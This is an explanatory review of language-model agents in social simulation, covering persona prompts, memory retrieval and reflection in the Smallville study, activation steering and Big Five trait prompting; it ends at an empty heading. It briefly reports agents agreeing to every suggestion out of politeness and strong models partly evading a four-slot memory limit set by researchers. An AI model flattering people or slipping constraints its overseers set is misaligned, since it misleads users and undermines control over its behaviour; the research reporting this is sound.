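# Memory, personality and motivation as parameters of language-model agents in social simulation

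## What the agents are and how their attributes are set

In agent-based social simulation, a researcher studies society by writing a program with many simulated individuals, or agents, giving each a way of choosing what to do, and observing how the group behaves as they interact. The classical models used very simple rules. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households of two kinds live on a grid, and a household moves when too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Separate neighbourhoods form even when every household would accept a mixed one. In 1996, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell extended the approach to an artificial society with seasonal migration, combat and the spread of disease. Rules like these fit in a few lines of code, so anyone can read them, change a threshold and see the effect.

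In the newer kind of simulation, a large language model replaces the rules. The modeller describes a person and a situation in words, and the program treats the model's reply as what that person does or says. An agent, in this sense, is a language model that a program calls repeatedly with a description of one simulated person, their situation and usually a memory, so that it acts as that person over time. A simulated respondent is a simpler case, in which the model answers survey or experiment questions as a described person but does not continue to act as that person in a simulation.

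A language model produces some response to any situation that can be described in words, whereas a hand-written rule covers only the cases its author foresaw. But with a language model, nobody writes down the behavioural assumptions any more. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the explicit rules of classical models, which other researchers can inspect and dispute, with a decision mechanism somewhere in a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. An agent described as a 61-year-old woman may behave as such women do, or only as the training text would lead one to expect, and the transcript would look much the same either way.

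### One agent's prompt

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) explains that language models are stateless, meaning they carry no information over from one call to the next. Whatever makes an agent a particular person must therefore be trained into the model beforehand or supplied with every call. Most simulations supply it in the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The table shows how to build such a prompt for an invented agent, Ruth Okafor.

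| Line in the prompt | Attribute | Where the line comes from |
|---|---|---|
| You are Ruth Okafor. | Name | Fixed description of Ruth |
| You are 61 years old and a woman. | Age and gender | Fixed description of Ruth |
| Your personality, from 1 (low) to 5 (high): openness 2, conscientiousness 4, extraversion 2, agreeableness 3, neuroticism 4. | Trait scores | Fixed description of Ruth |
| You remember: on Tuesday your neighbour Daniel borrowed your ladder and promised to return it the next day. | Memory | Record of Ruth's past |
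| You remember: last winter Daniel drove you to hospital in the middle of the night. | Memory | Record of Ruth's past |
| Your wish for company is 8 out of 10. | Need level | A number the program updates |
| You want to mend the shed roof before it rains. | Goal | The modeller, or an earlier reply of the model |
| It is Friday evening. Daniel is at your gate, without the ladder, and invites you to dinner. | Current scene | The simulated world |
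| State in one sentence what you do. | None | The same for every agent |

The fixed description of Ruth is her persona, and using a persona to change what a model writes is called persona conditioning. Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, divide an agent's description into a stable core, such as traits and values, and a changing state, which the program reassembles at each step. Ruth's changing state includes memories and a need level. The program keeps a record of her experiences outside the model, called the memory store, and copies a few entries that seem relevant to the scene into the prompt. It cannot copy everything because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this limit as the main reason for building memory systems. The program sets the need level by simple arithmetic, raising it while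 Ruth is alone and lowering it after she has had company.

Suppose the model replies that Ruth accepts and asks Daniel to bring the ladder round tomorrow. The program stores this as a new memory, moves Ruth to the dinner table, lowers her wish for company and builds the next prompt. Real templates are similar. The one in *PersonaArena* (2026) instructs the model to write an action that fits the character's personality, state and surroundings, without repeating anything from recent memories.

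Ruth's prompt does not specify how much each line should count. A classical modeller would have had to write a formula that determines whether a score of 8 for wanting company outweighs annoyance about a ladder. Here the language model determines the weighting, which may change if the program retrieves the memory of the ladder but not the one of the hospital.

The trait scores follow the Big Five, psychology's standard description of personality. The five traits, each a continuum, are openness (curiosity and a liking for new ideas), conscientiousness (order and reliability), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and readiness to cooperate) and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and low mood). To measure them, psychologists ask people to rate statements about themselves, typically from 1 to 5, reverse the ratings of statements that describe the opposite of a trait, and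 average the ratings for each trait. A score therefore summarises how somebody tends to behave across many situations, and two people can get the same score from quite different answers. In a prompt, the score becomes an instruction, and a model given "extraversion 2" could portray Ruth as shy, aloof or just fond of quiet.

### Training and activations

A modeller can also build attributes into the model itself by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. A model fine-tuned on enough of Ruth's letters might write like her without being given a description of her. Mou, Ding and colleagues (2024), in their survey of the field, *From Individual to Society*, judge that fine-tuning makes better use of large datasets than prompting does. The training examples can also be choices people made. Taillandier's review describes Centaur, a model trained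 on data from many psychological experiments. Fine-tuning is still less common than prompting in simulations, partly because suitable records of behaviour are scarce. Li and Tao (2026) warn in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* that training on stories and life histories may improve how an agent describes its motives without making it act on them when the incentives change.

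Activation steering leaves the weights alone and alters activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) gives the recipe. The researchers collect activations from examples that show a trait and from examples that lack it, average each set and subtract, which gives a steering vector:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

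While the model writes, they add a multiple of this vector at one layer, so that h becomes h + αv. They used layer 15 in their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The strength α seems the closest thing here to a dial, because it acts on the model directly rather than through wording. But when *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) applied the method to the Big Five, explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode the vectors.

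### Parameters that the model interprets

Changing the threshold parameter in Schelling's model changes one thing about the households, and the modeller knows exactly what. Ruth's attributes work only partly in this way. A modeller can raise her agreeableness from 3 to 5, leave every other word unchanged, run the scene several hundred times with each value and compare the results, but can't control how the language model interprets the new number.

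Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed that changing one detail in a prompt can change what the model assumes about others. They had GPT-4o-mini play a shopper and varied only the price of a product, for 40 products at 11 prices each. As the price rose, so did the model's answers about what the shopper had paid last time and what a competing product cost. These prices do move together in real shops, and a model trained on text about shops will link them, but an experiment on price needs the other prices held constant. Because they weren't, the simulated shoppers first bought more as the price rose, then less, whereas demand fell as prices rose among 991 Americans who answered the same purchase questions. Adding demographic details to the prompt helped somewhat, and telling the model how the experiment varied the price helped in every model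 they tried.

The same thing happens to people's characteristics. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of a 30-year-old man talking to a fitness coach. The model may continue the conversation as a serious athlete would if the coach is technical, or as a less active man would if the coach speaks in generalities. Let L be the attributes in the prompt, X everything about the person that the prompt leaves out, and A the condition under study. In an experiment on human subjects, random assignment gives X the same distribution, P(X | L), in every condition. The model infers X from the whole prompt, including A, so its replies come from something closer to P(X | A, L).

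To detect this, Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about things the condition could not have changed, such as race, citizenship and party. Most models received 100 personas that stated only age and sex, with 30 trials each. Most models' answers differed between conditions. Sampling noise alone would produce some difference, so its size matters less than how it changed as the personas became more detailed. A longer persona does not always give better control. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first widened the gap for several models, and it narrowed once the persona included answers to questions close to the experiment's topic.

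Real women of 61 differ from real men of 61 in income and much else, so a model that shifts these along with gender may be representing the population accurately. The modeller's mistake is to read the outcome as the effect of gender with all else equal.

### The default disposition of assistant models

When a prompt gives little detail about a person, the model falls back on the character it was trained to play, which for most language models is a helpful, harmless assistant rather than an average human being. Mou and colleagues count this preset role among the main obstacles to simulating people by prompt. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located the role inside three open models. They had each model play 275 characters, averaged its activations for each one, and looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, that direction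 ran from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the default character lay almost at the consultants' end. A model given a role close to that end, such as lawyer, would typically adopt it but still call itself a language model. A similar analysis of traits put calm, methodical and conscientious on the assistant's side, and bitter, flippant and mercurial on the far side. A modeller who asks for a careless or spiteful agent is therefore asking the model to depart from the character it was trained to play.

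The default also affects whatever the modeller leaves unspecified. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025), models invented the participants of simulated chatrooms. Depending on the model, between 27% and 62% of these people were professionals, compared with about 10% of the world's workforce. At most 6.4% did farm work or elementary labour, compared with 40% of the world's workforce. The researchers also counted occupations in a large collection of books and found the same slant, so assistant training is not the only cause. The simulated conversations were more positive and more repetitive than human ones in all eight models.

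In games, the models' default behavior is usually to cooperate. The standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that GPT-4o cooperated more than human participants in three games, and that it would cooperate even after the other player had defected. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people whose opponents changed between rounds cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several small open models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

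This tendency has exceptions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games in which Llama 3 exploited any opponent who did not always cooperate, while the older Llama 2 was more forgiving than people are. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering contribute less to a common pool than ordinary models. A modeller therefore needs to know how the particular model in use behaves by default, and can find out by running it with an empty persona.

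### Five tests of realism

Researchers who call a simulation realistic may mean any of five things.

- Believability: people who watch the agents or read their conversations find them human-like.
- Group averages: the mean answer, or the rate of some behaviour, matches that of the real group.
- Spread within a group: simulated members differ from one another as much as real ones do. Too little variety is flattening; exaggerating what sets a group apart is caricature.
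- Accuracy about individuals: an agent modelled on a particular person answers as that person did. People do not repeat their own answers perfectly, so researchers often divide by the person's own consistency, which gives normalised accuracy.
- Collective patterns: interaction among the agents produces the outcome seen in real groups, such as segregation or a decline in cooperation.

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, concluded that the field pays too little attention to validation of any kind. Much of the existing validation concerns whether agents are believable, which is weak evidence for other kinds of validity because, as Li and Tao argue, many different ways of deciding produce equally plausible text. Taillandier and colleagues cite a version of the Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of cases.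 That result is impressive as conversation, but it doesn't show how GPT-4.5 would vote or spend money in a given person's place.

A simulation can pass one statistical test and fail another. If half of a group always cooperates and half never does, a simulation in which everyone cooperates half the time has the right average but no spread between individuals. Randomly reassigning a group's real answers among its members preserves the average and spread but loses accuracy about individuals. Gui and Toubia cite 11 behavioural-economics experiments in which simulations predicted individual answers well but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

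A simulation can reproduce a collective pattern even if its individual agents are quite unrealistic. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) points to a simulation with language-model agents that reproduced Schelling's segregation although the agents behaved simply and much alike. This is useful to anyone who cares only about the pattern, but it is little evidence that the individual agents are realistic, since many different rules lead to the same pattern.

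Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, applied several of these tests to one simulation. They compared agents with people from an earlier experiment who had played the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with their neighbours on a network. The agents had the same networks and payoffs, but colours replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" to make the model less likely to recognise the game. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. On a regular grid of 625 players, agents cooperated in 29% of rounds on average and people in 37%. But cooperation rates varied much less between agents (standard deviation 0.069) than between people (0.170), so the simulation had hardly any of the stubborn cooperators and defectors found in the human group.

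On an irregular network the spread came much closer to the human one, at 0.148 against 0.158. Even there, a population of players who all cooperated at random, at the human average rate, fitted the human distribution better than the agents did, though these players started with the advantage of the correct average. The agents' decision rules also differed from people's. On the grid, agents that had just defected responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people who had just defected. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some measures closer to the human data but did not correct the decision rules. Labelling the agents as students, or giving them a gender, made no qualitative difference.

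The agreement on the group trend is also partly due to how the model was chosen. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models, which produced markedly different levels of cooperation under identical rules, and kept the version of Llama 4 whose average was closest to the human data.

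## The simulated town of 2023: memory, reflection and plans

Ruth's prompt held two memories out of the hundreds that even a few simulated days produce, and which two the program chose could determine how she treated Daniel. Most later simulations choose memories with some version of the method that Park, Morris and colleagues designed for a small simulated town in *Generative Agents* (2023). The town, Smallville, was drawn in the style of the computer game The Sims and had houses, a park, a café, a bar, a few shops and 25 inhabitants. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, played all of them. Although that model is long out of date, simulations still use the design. For example, the agents in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) store what they observe, along with the model's rating of its importance, and retrieve a few memories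 by a weighted score.

### From one paragraph to a working day

The researchers wrote one paragraph about each inhabitant. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people. He lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, a music student. He thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man, and he likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno. At the start of the simulation, the program split this paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as a separate memory for John.

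Persona and memory therefore overlap much more than they do in Ruth's prompt. John has a fixed name, age and short list of traits (Eddy's are friendly, outgoing and hospitable), but the program assembles the rest of his self-description from the memory store. At intervals, it retrieves memories about his core characteristics, current occupation and feelings about his recent progress in life. The model summarises each group, and the program includes the summaries in many of his prompts until the next update. His self-description can therefore change as he gains experience.

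The simulation advances in small steps of game time. At each step, the program describes to an agent the people and objects within its visual range and stores these observations in its memory. It then retrieves related earlier memories and prompts the model to decide whether the agent should continue its current plan or react. The model outputs the resulting action as a sentence, for example that Isabella Rodriguez is making espresso for a customer. The program then has the model choose a suitable place from those Isabella knows, moves her figure there, and prompts the model for the new state of the objects she uses, so the coffee machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". Nearby agents observe the change, and the program stores it in their memories too.

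### Which memories reach the prompt

Summarising all of an agent's memories avoids having to choose among them, but it gave a dull result for Isabella, who works at the café. Asked what she was passionate about, she talked about collaborating on events and keeping the café clean. When the prompt instead contained a few well-chosen memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and about the Valentine's Day party she was planning.

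Park and colleagues choose memories by giving each one a score:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

All three weights are 1. Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. That retrieval may be much later than the event itself. Importance is the model's rating of how poignant the event is, a whole number from 1 to 10 assigned once, when the program stores the memory. The model gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8.

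To measure relevance, the program converts each memory and a description of the current situation into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then computes the cosine of the angle between each memory's embedding and the situation's, which is higher when the texts concern similar things. It rescales each of the three quantities to run from 0 to 1 across the whole memory store by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range. The highest-scoring memories go into the prompt until it is full.

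Suppose Ruth's store contains only three memories when Daniel appears at her gate at six on Friday evening. The importance ratings and similarities in the table are invented. Each cell shows the raw value followed by the rescaled one.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth watered her tomatoes this morning. | 10 | 0.951 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
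| Daniel borrowed her ladder and promised to return it the next day. | 72 | 0.697 → 0.73 | 3 → 0.25 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.98 |
| Daniel drove her to hospital last winter. | 2,000 | 0.000 → 0.00 | 9 → 1.00 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 1.58 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, the program includes the ladder memory, and Ruth meets Daniel with a grievance and no reason for gratitude. But suppose she had mentioned the hospital to a friend on Thursday evening. The program would have last retrieved the hospital memory 24 hours ago, so its rescaled recency would be 0.75 and its score would rise to 2.33. The ladder memory's score would drop to 1.25, because it would now have gone longest without being retrieved. Ruth's passing conversation with her friend would therefore have changed how she received Daniel.

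The ladder's score fell by 0.73 points although nothing about the ladder had changed, because rescaling makes every score depend on the other entries in the store. Such swings are smaller in a store with hundreds of entries. Rescaling also makes the decay factor of 0.995 matter less. Raw recency falls only to 0.79 after 48 hours without retrieval, but in a two-day simulation the program stretches the range of recency values to run from 0 to 1.

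### Reflection and plans

With retrieval alone, an agent has only separate incidents to draw on. When Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, had to name one acquaintance to spend an hour with, a model given only his observations picked Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he met most often, though the two only ever passed each other. Klaus lacked a general statement that he and Maria Lopez both cared about research.

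Reflection produces such statements. The program adds up the importance ratings of an agent's latest observations and starts a reflection when the sum passes 150. Around a hundred chores rated 1 or 2 would be enough, or fewer than twenty events rated 8. In practice, agents reflected two or three times a day. The program gives the model the agent's 100 most recent memories and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions it could answer from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. It then retrieves memories for each question and prompts the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the memories that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification.

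The program stores each insight as a new memory, which it can then select for the prompt like any other. Later reflections can draw on earlier ones, so statements about an agent become increasingly abstract. With reflections available, Klaus chose Maria. Researchers can trace an insight to the memories it cites, but the procedure does not test whether the insight is right. If the model misreads an agent early on, that error can shape the agent's later behaviour.

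Plans are meant to keep an agent's actions coherent over time. When the researchers gave the model only Klaus's background and the time and asked what he should do, he ate lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one, though each answer was sensible on its own. To prevent this, the program has the model write a plan for the day in five to eight parts, based on the agent's self-description and a summary of the previous day. It then breaks the near future into hour-long blocks and those into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes, each with a place, a starting time and a duration. It also stores plans in memory, so it can retrieve them when the agent makes other decisions.

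An agent can also abandon a plan. In one example, John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The program retrieves what John knows about Eddy, including that Eddy likes to walk there while thinking about music, and puts this in a prompt about whether John should react. The model's response suggests that John ask Eddy about his composition. The program then rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates a conversation, in which each line depends on what the speaker remembers about the other person.

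Smallville's inhabitants don't have levels of need like Ruth's wish for company. Klaus eats because it is lunchtime in his plan. His goals come either from the paragraph the researchers wrote or from the model.

### What the raters compared

To test whether these components mattered, Park and colleagues asked agents 25 questions at the end of a two-day run. There were five questions each about the agents' knowledge of themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises ("Your breakfast is burning!") and their opinions of people they had met. In an ablation, the agents answered again with parts of their memory switched off. One crowdworker per agent also answered in the agent's voice, after watching a replay of its life and reading its memories.

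One hundred other people, recruited online, each watched a replay of one agent's life and had access to everything in its memory store. Each person ranked the five answers to one question of each kind from most to least believable. The researchers converted the ranks into ratings using TrueSkill, a system for rating players of online games. A higher rating means winning more comparisons.

| Who answered | Rating |
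|---|---|
| Agent with observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker in the agent's role | 22.95 |
| Agent without any of the three | 21.21 |

All differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agent with no memory. TrueSkill's standard settings start every player at 25, and the average rating here is close to 25. If the researchers used those settings, the full agent would win about nine in ten comparisons with the agent that had no memory, and about seven in ten with the agent that lacked only reflections.

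Park and colleagues report an effect size of d = 8.16 between the full agent and the one with no memory, which they describe as eight standard deviations. Normally, d compares a difference between averages with the spread among individuals. The standard deviation of a TrueSkill rating, about 0.7 here, instead measures uncertainty about the rating and shrinks as raters make more comparisons, so 8.16 isn't comparable to effect sizes from ordinary psychology experiments. It also doesn't match the published ratings, which give a value of about 12.

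Every agent in the comparison drew its answers from two days simulated with the full design. The ratings therefore show only how much reflections and plans helped in an interview. Two days simulated without them might have gone quite differently. The researchers used this method because separate runs would have diverged too far to compare, and they expect the true differences to be larger than the measured ones.

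The raters judged only believability. There was no real John Lin to interview, and the researchers did not compare the town with any matched group of real people. The crowdworkers were playing characters they did not know, and the researchers included them as a check on basic competence, so their low rating does not mean that the agents were more human than people. Raters who can read everything an agent has experienced may well prefer answers that agree with the record, even though a real person might have forgotten much of it.

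### The party, the election and the mistakes

The researchers also ran the 25 agents together for two game days and tracked how two pieces of news spread. At the start, only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café. By the end, eight agents knew about Sam's candidacy and 13 knew about the party. For each agent that claimed to know, the researchers found the conversation in which it had learned the news. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to 222 out of a possible 300.

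Isabella invited customers and decorated the café with help from Maria. The researchers had given Maria a crush on Klaus, and she asked him to come with her. Of the 12 agents who had heard about the party, five came. Three of the others said they were busy, including Rajiv, a painter preparing for a show. The remaining four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. People do this too, but the Smallville agents may have done it only because the invitation was not among the memories in the prompt when the model planned their day.

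This was a single run with no human group for comparison. A simple rule under which each agent passes on news with a fixed probability would also have spread the invitation. *I apologize for my actions* (2025), a later study of generative agents, found that they held realistic conversations but were robust to the spread of information and misinformation, which limited their ability to simulate how information spreads among people.

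Some of the agents' errors in Smallville came from failing to retrieve relevant memories. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy but said he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom remembered that he meant to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but not the conversation in which he had heard about the party, so he wasn't sure it was happening.

Agents rarely invented whole events, but they added details. Isabella knew that Sam was running for office and added, with no basis in her memories, that he would make an announcement the next day. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the model's training data about the eighteenth-century economist. Agents also made mistakes about places. Some entered shops after closing time, or walked into a one-person dormitory bathroom that was already occupied, since dormitory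 bathrooms usually hold several people. As agents learned about more places, some started going to the bar for lunch.

The agents were also too polite. Mei greeted her own husband formally and ended their conversations by telling him it had been good talking to him. Isabella rarely said no to suggestions for her party, even when they had nothing to do with her interests, such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. Later, when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. The researchers suspect instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests helpfully. Smallville's design can make the effect permanent, because the program writes an agent's self-description from its memories, including every time it politely agreed. Isabella's new interest in literature may therefore reflect the model's tendency to agree more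 than anything in her persona.

### Remembering better than people

A Smallville agent never deletes a memory. It forgets something only when the program leaves it out of the prompt, and a model can repeat what is in its prompt almost word for word. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, measured how much this differs from human memory. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had to repeat digits forwards or backwards, recognise words they had already seen, keep track of who lived in which city as people moved, and answer questions about stories and maps that were no longer on the screen.

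People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. To compare people and models on all tasks, Wang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one set of scores would have to move to match the distribution of the other. They divided this distance by the range of possible scores and subtracted the result from 1, so that a value of 1 means identical distributions. Most models scored about 0.6 on average. Llama 3 8B, a small older model, reached 0.77 because it was worse at several tasks. It recognised about 42 words before making too many errors, close to the human average of 34, while most of the other models reached the maximum of 100.

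Instructing the models to act like people did little to fix this. The researchers told them to simulate a human participant and reminded them that people have limited memory and make mistakes, but GPT-5.4's average rose only from 0.626 to 0.638. In the task about who lived where, the instruction made GPT-5.4 more accurate and therefore less like a person. The main exception was retelling a story, where most models became clearly more human-like.

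Restricting the memory itself worked better. The model read the material, saved notes in at most four slots, and then answered from the notes alone. Four is a common estimate of how many chunks people can hold in mind at once. GPT-5.4's average rose to 0.743, and the average for Qwen3-8B, a small model run with step-by-step reasoning, rose from 0.602 to 0.865. The strongest models partly evaded the limit. The instructions allowed at most three digits per slot, or 12 in total, but Claude Opus 4.6 still repeated all 20 digits and GPT-5.4 repeated 19.

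Even where the scores were similar, the errors differed. When models reminded of human limits got a sequence of digits wrong, 87% of their answers still had the right length, usually with one or two digits changed in the middle. For people, the figure was 55%. Models with four slots tended to lose the end of the sequence. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, the reminded models 56% and the models with four slots 94%.

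Examples of people's real performance helped only when they came from the same task. GPT-5.4 became more human-like at repeating digits after reading how five people had done at it, but not after reading how people had done at recognising words. It had apparently learned what typical results look like in one task rather than a general limit on memory.

Wang and colleagues also tried a practical use for the simulated readers, predicting which of two short biographies people would remember better. The best simulated reader, Llama 3 8B with four slots, matched the results from 100 human readers in about 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

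These experiments concern what a model does with material it has been shown. Retrieval in Smallville adds a different kind of forgetting, which they did not test. A modeller can also directly limit how many past encounters an agent remembers, as researchers have done in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But either way, an agent will recall whatever reaches its prompt with a precision that few people have. If Ruth's program retrieves the memory of the ladder, she will know what day Daniel borrowed it and exactly what he promised.

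### A memory that favours bad events

People's memories are also selective. They tend to remember insults for longer than compliments, whereas Smallville's score takes no account of whether an event was pleasant. *Agentic Large Language Models* contains an exercise in which students add this bias and observe the effect. The setting is a café with three agents. Dolores and Maeve are baristas with matching personalities, and Bernard, their moody manager, is a source of stress for both. Maeve has the standard memory. For Dolores, the program adds a fourth term, V, to the retrieval score:

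score = recency + relevance + importance + V

The program rescales the strength of a memory's emotion, good or bad, to between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by 1.5 if the emotion is negative. If one customer insults Dolores and another praises her, and both memories are as emotional as possible, the memory of the insult gains 1.5 points and the memory of the praise gains 1. A neutral memory gains no points.

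The book reports measurable shifts in behaviour over time but gives no figures. The design also leaves the cause uncertain. The extra term favours pleasant memories over neutral ones too, so Dolores is more likely than Maeve to remember emotional events of every kind. A third barista with the extra term but without the factor of 1.5 would separate the two effects. With only one agent of each type, a difference could also arise because Bernard happened to be ruder to one of them.

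Elsewhere, the book describes the bias as a higher importance rating when a memory is stored. That would be a different experiment, because importance also counts towards the threshold for reflection. Dolores would reflect more often after a bad day and base more of her general conclusions about herself and others on that day.

*PsychoAgent* (2026) reports numbers for a related design, but only from one illustrative story about a family conflict. After the agents were prompted to reflect, the weight of negative memories fell from about 0.88 to 0.52 for one agent, Sara, but only from 0.67 to 0.64 for another, Bob.

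In *Sentipolis* (2026), Fu, Chen and colleagues tested emotion in memory on a larger scale, over thousands of interactions. They wanted to prevent what they call emotional amnesia, in which an agent's feelings do not carry over from one encounter to the next. Each agent has a continuing mood, described by its levels of pleasure, arousal and control, and the program tags memories with emotions. The agents formed reciprocal relationships and a stable community, which the researchers did not see with Smallville's design. Adding emotion made agents based on more capable models more believable, but it could make those based on smaller models less believable.

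## Setting Big Five traits, and whether behaviour follows

Ruth's prompt listed her traits as numbers, with no description of what an extraversion of 2 looks like. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) instead described traits with graded adjectives and measured the effect with questionnaires that psychologists give to people. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, followed in 2025. The larger models' questionnaire scores moved much as the researchers intended. Most of the later work addresses the harder question of whether an agent with the right scores also behaves accordingly.

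### Adjectives at nine strengths

The method relies on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that everyday language has words for the important differences in personality. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg compiled a list of 70 adjective scales, such as silent to talkative, that capture the Big Five when people rate one another or themselves. The researchers wanted to use a questionnaire that divides each trait into six narrower facets, and Goldberg's list did not cover all of them. A psychometrician on the project added scales for the missing facets, bringing the total to 104.

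Qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" turn each pair of opposites into nine levels. For one facet of extraversion, level 1 is "extremely silent", level 3 is "silent", level 5 is "neither silent nor talkative" and level 9 is "extremely talkative". The prompt applies the same level to all of a trait's adjectives. Ruth's extraversion of 2 out of 5 would correspond to level 3, so her prompt would describe her as silent, unenergetic and so on. These adjectives give the model more detail than a number does, but they also rule out personalities that the number allowed, such as a Ruth who avoids parties but is lively with two old friends.

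### Giving a questionnaire to a model

The main questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 statements, such as "I am the life of the party". The researchers put each statement in a separate prompt with a five-point scale. They took whichever of the five answers the model gave the highest probability, rather than having it write one. Because the prompts were separate, the model could not see its earlier answers and make its later answers consistent with them.

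Evaluating a questionnaire statistically requires many respondents, and a model is only one. The researchers therefore created 1,250 simulated respondents per model by combining 50 short self-descriptions (including details such as liking to remodel homes or having Halloween as a favourite holiday) with five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the response scale. Each simulated respondent answered 419 statements from the IPIP-NEO, from a shorter Big Five questionnaire and from 11 tests of related characteristics.

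Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. If eight statements all concern anxiety, a respondent who agrees with one should tend to agree with the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for k statements is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

When answers rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the separate variances, and α approaches 1. When answers are unrelated, α is near 0. For Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, reliability averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. For the same model without that training, it ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

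A reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore checked construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait it is named after. Extraversion on one questionnaire should correlate with extraversion on the other (convergent validity), and clearly less with the other four traits (discriminant validity). Scores should also relate to outside characteristics as they do in people, so agreeable respondents should report less aggression (criterion validity). GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM had an average convergent correlation of 0.90. This exceeded their correlations with other traits by about 0.5 on average, a larger gap than the 0.40 the researchers required. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the Smallville agents, had a convergent correlation of 0.84 but a gap of only 0.28, so its traits were hard to tell apart. Every model without instruction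 training failed both the convergent and discriminant tests.

The 1,250 respondents differed only in details such as Halloween and the wording of the scale, so the correlations describe how one model's answers vary together when such details change, not how people differ. Other studies have found the scores less dependable. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) reports that small changes in phrasing or role-play instructions shift them considerably. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models often agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. A questionnaire that reverses half its items turns such answers into a middling score, which looks like a moderate personality.

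### One trait at a time, then all five

To test control over single traits, the researchers set each of the five traits separately to each of the nine levels and combined every setting with the 50 self-descriptions. In 11 of the 12 models, the rank correlation between the level in the prompt and the questionnaire score averaged at least 0.80. Rank correlation shows only whether the scores came out in the right order, and the size of the change varied much more between models. Between the lowest and highest settings, the median score moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4 for the largest Flan-PaLM, and by 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Scores for traits that the prompt did not mention mostly stayed the same, with conscientiousness and neuroticism changing the most.

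An agent in a simulation usually has all five traits at once. When the researchers set every trait to "extremely low" or "extremely high", in all 32 combinations, they had less control over the traits than when they set one alone. For the small Flan-PaLM 8B, median agreeableness ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five. GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM did best, with average shifts of at least 2.5 points. The experiment used only extremes, so it doesn't establish how well a model can portray the far more common person who is slightly disorganised, fairly warm and average in everything else.

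### From answers to posts

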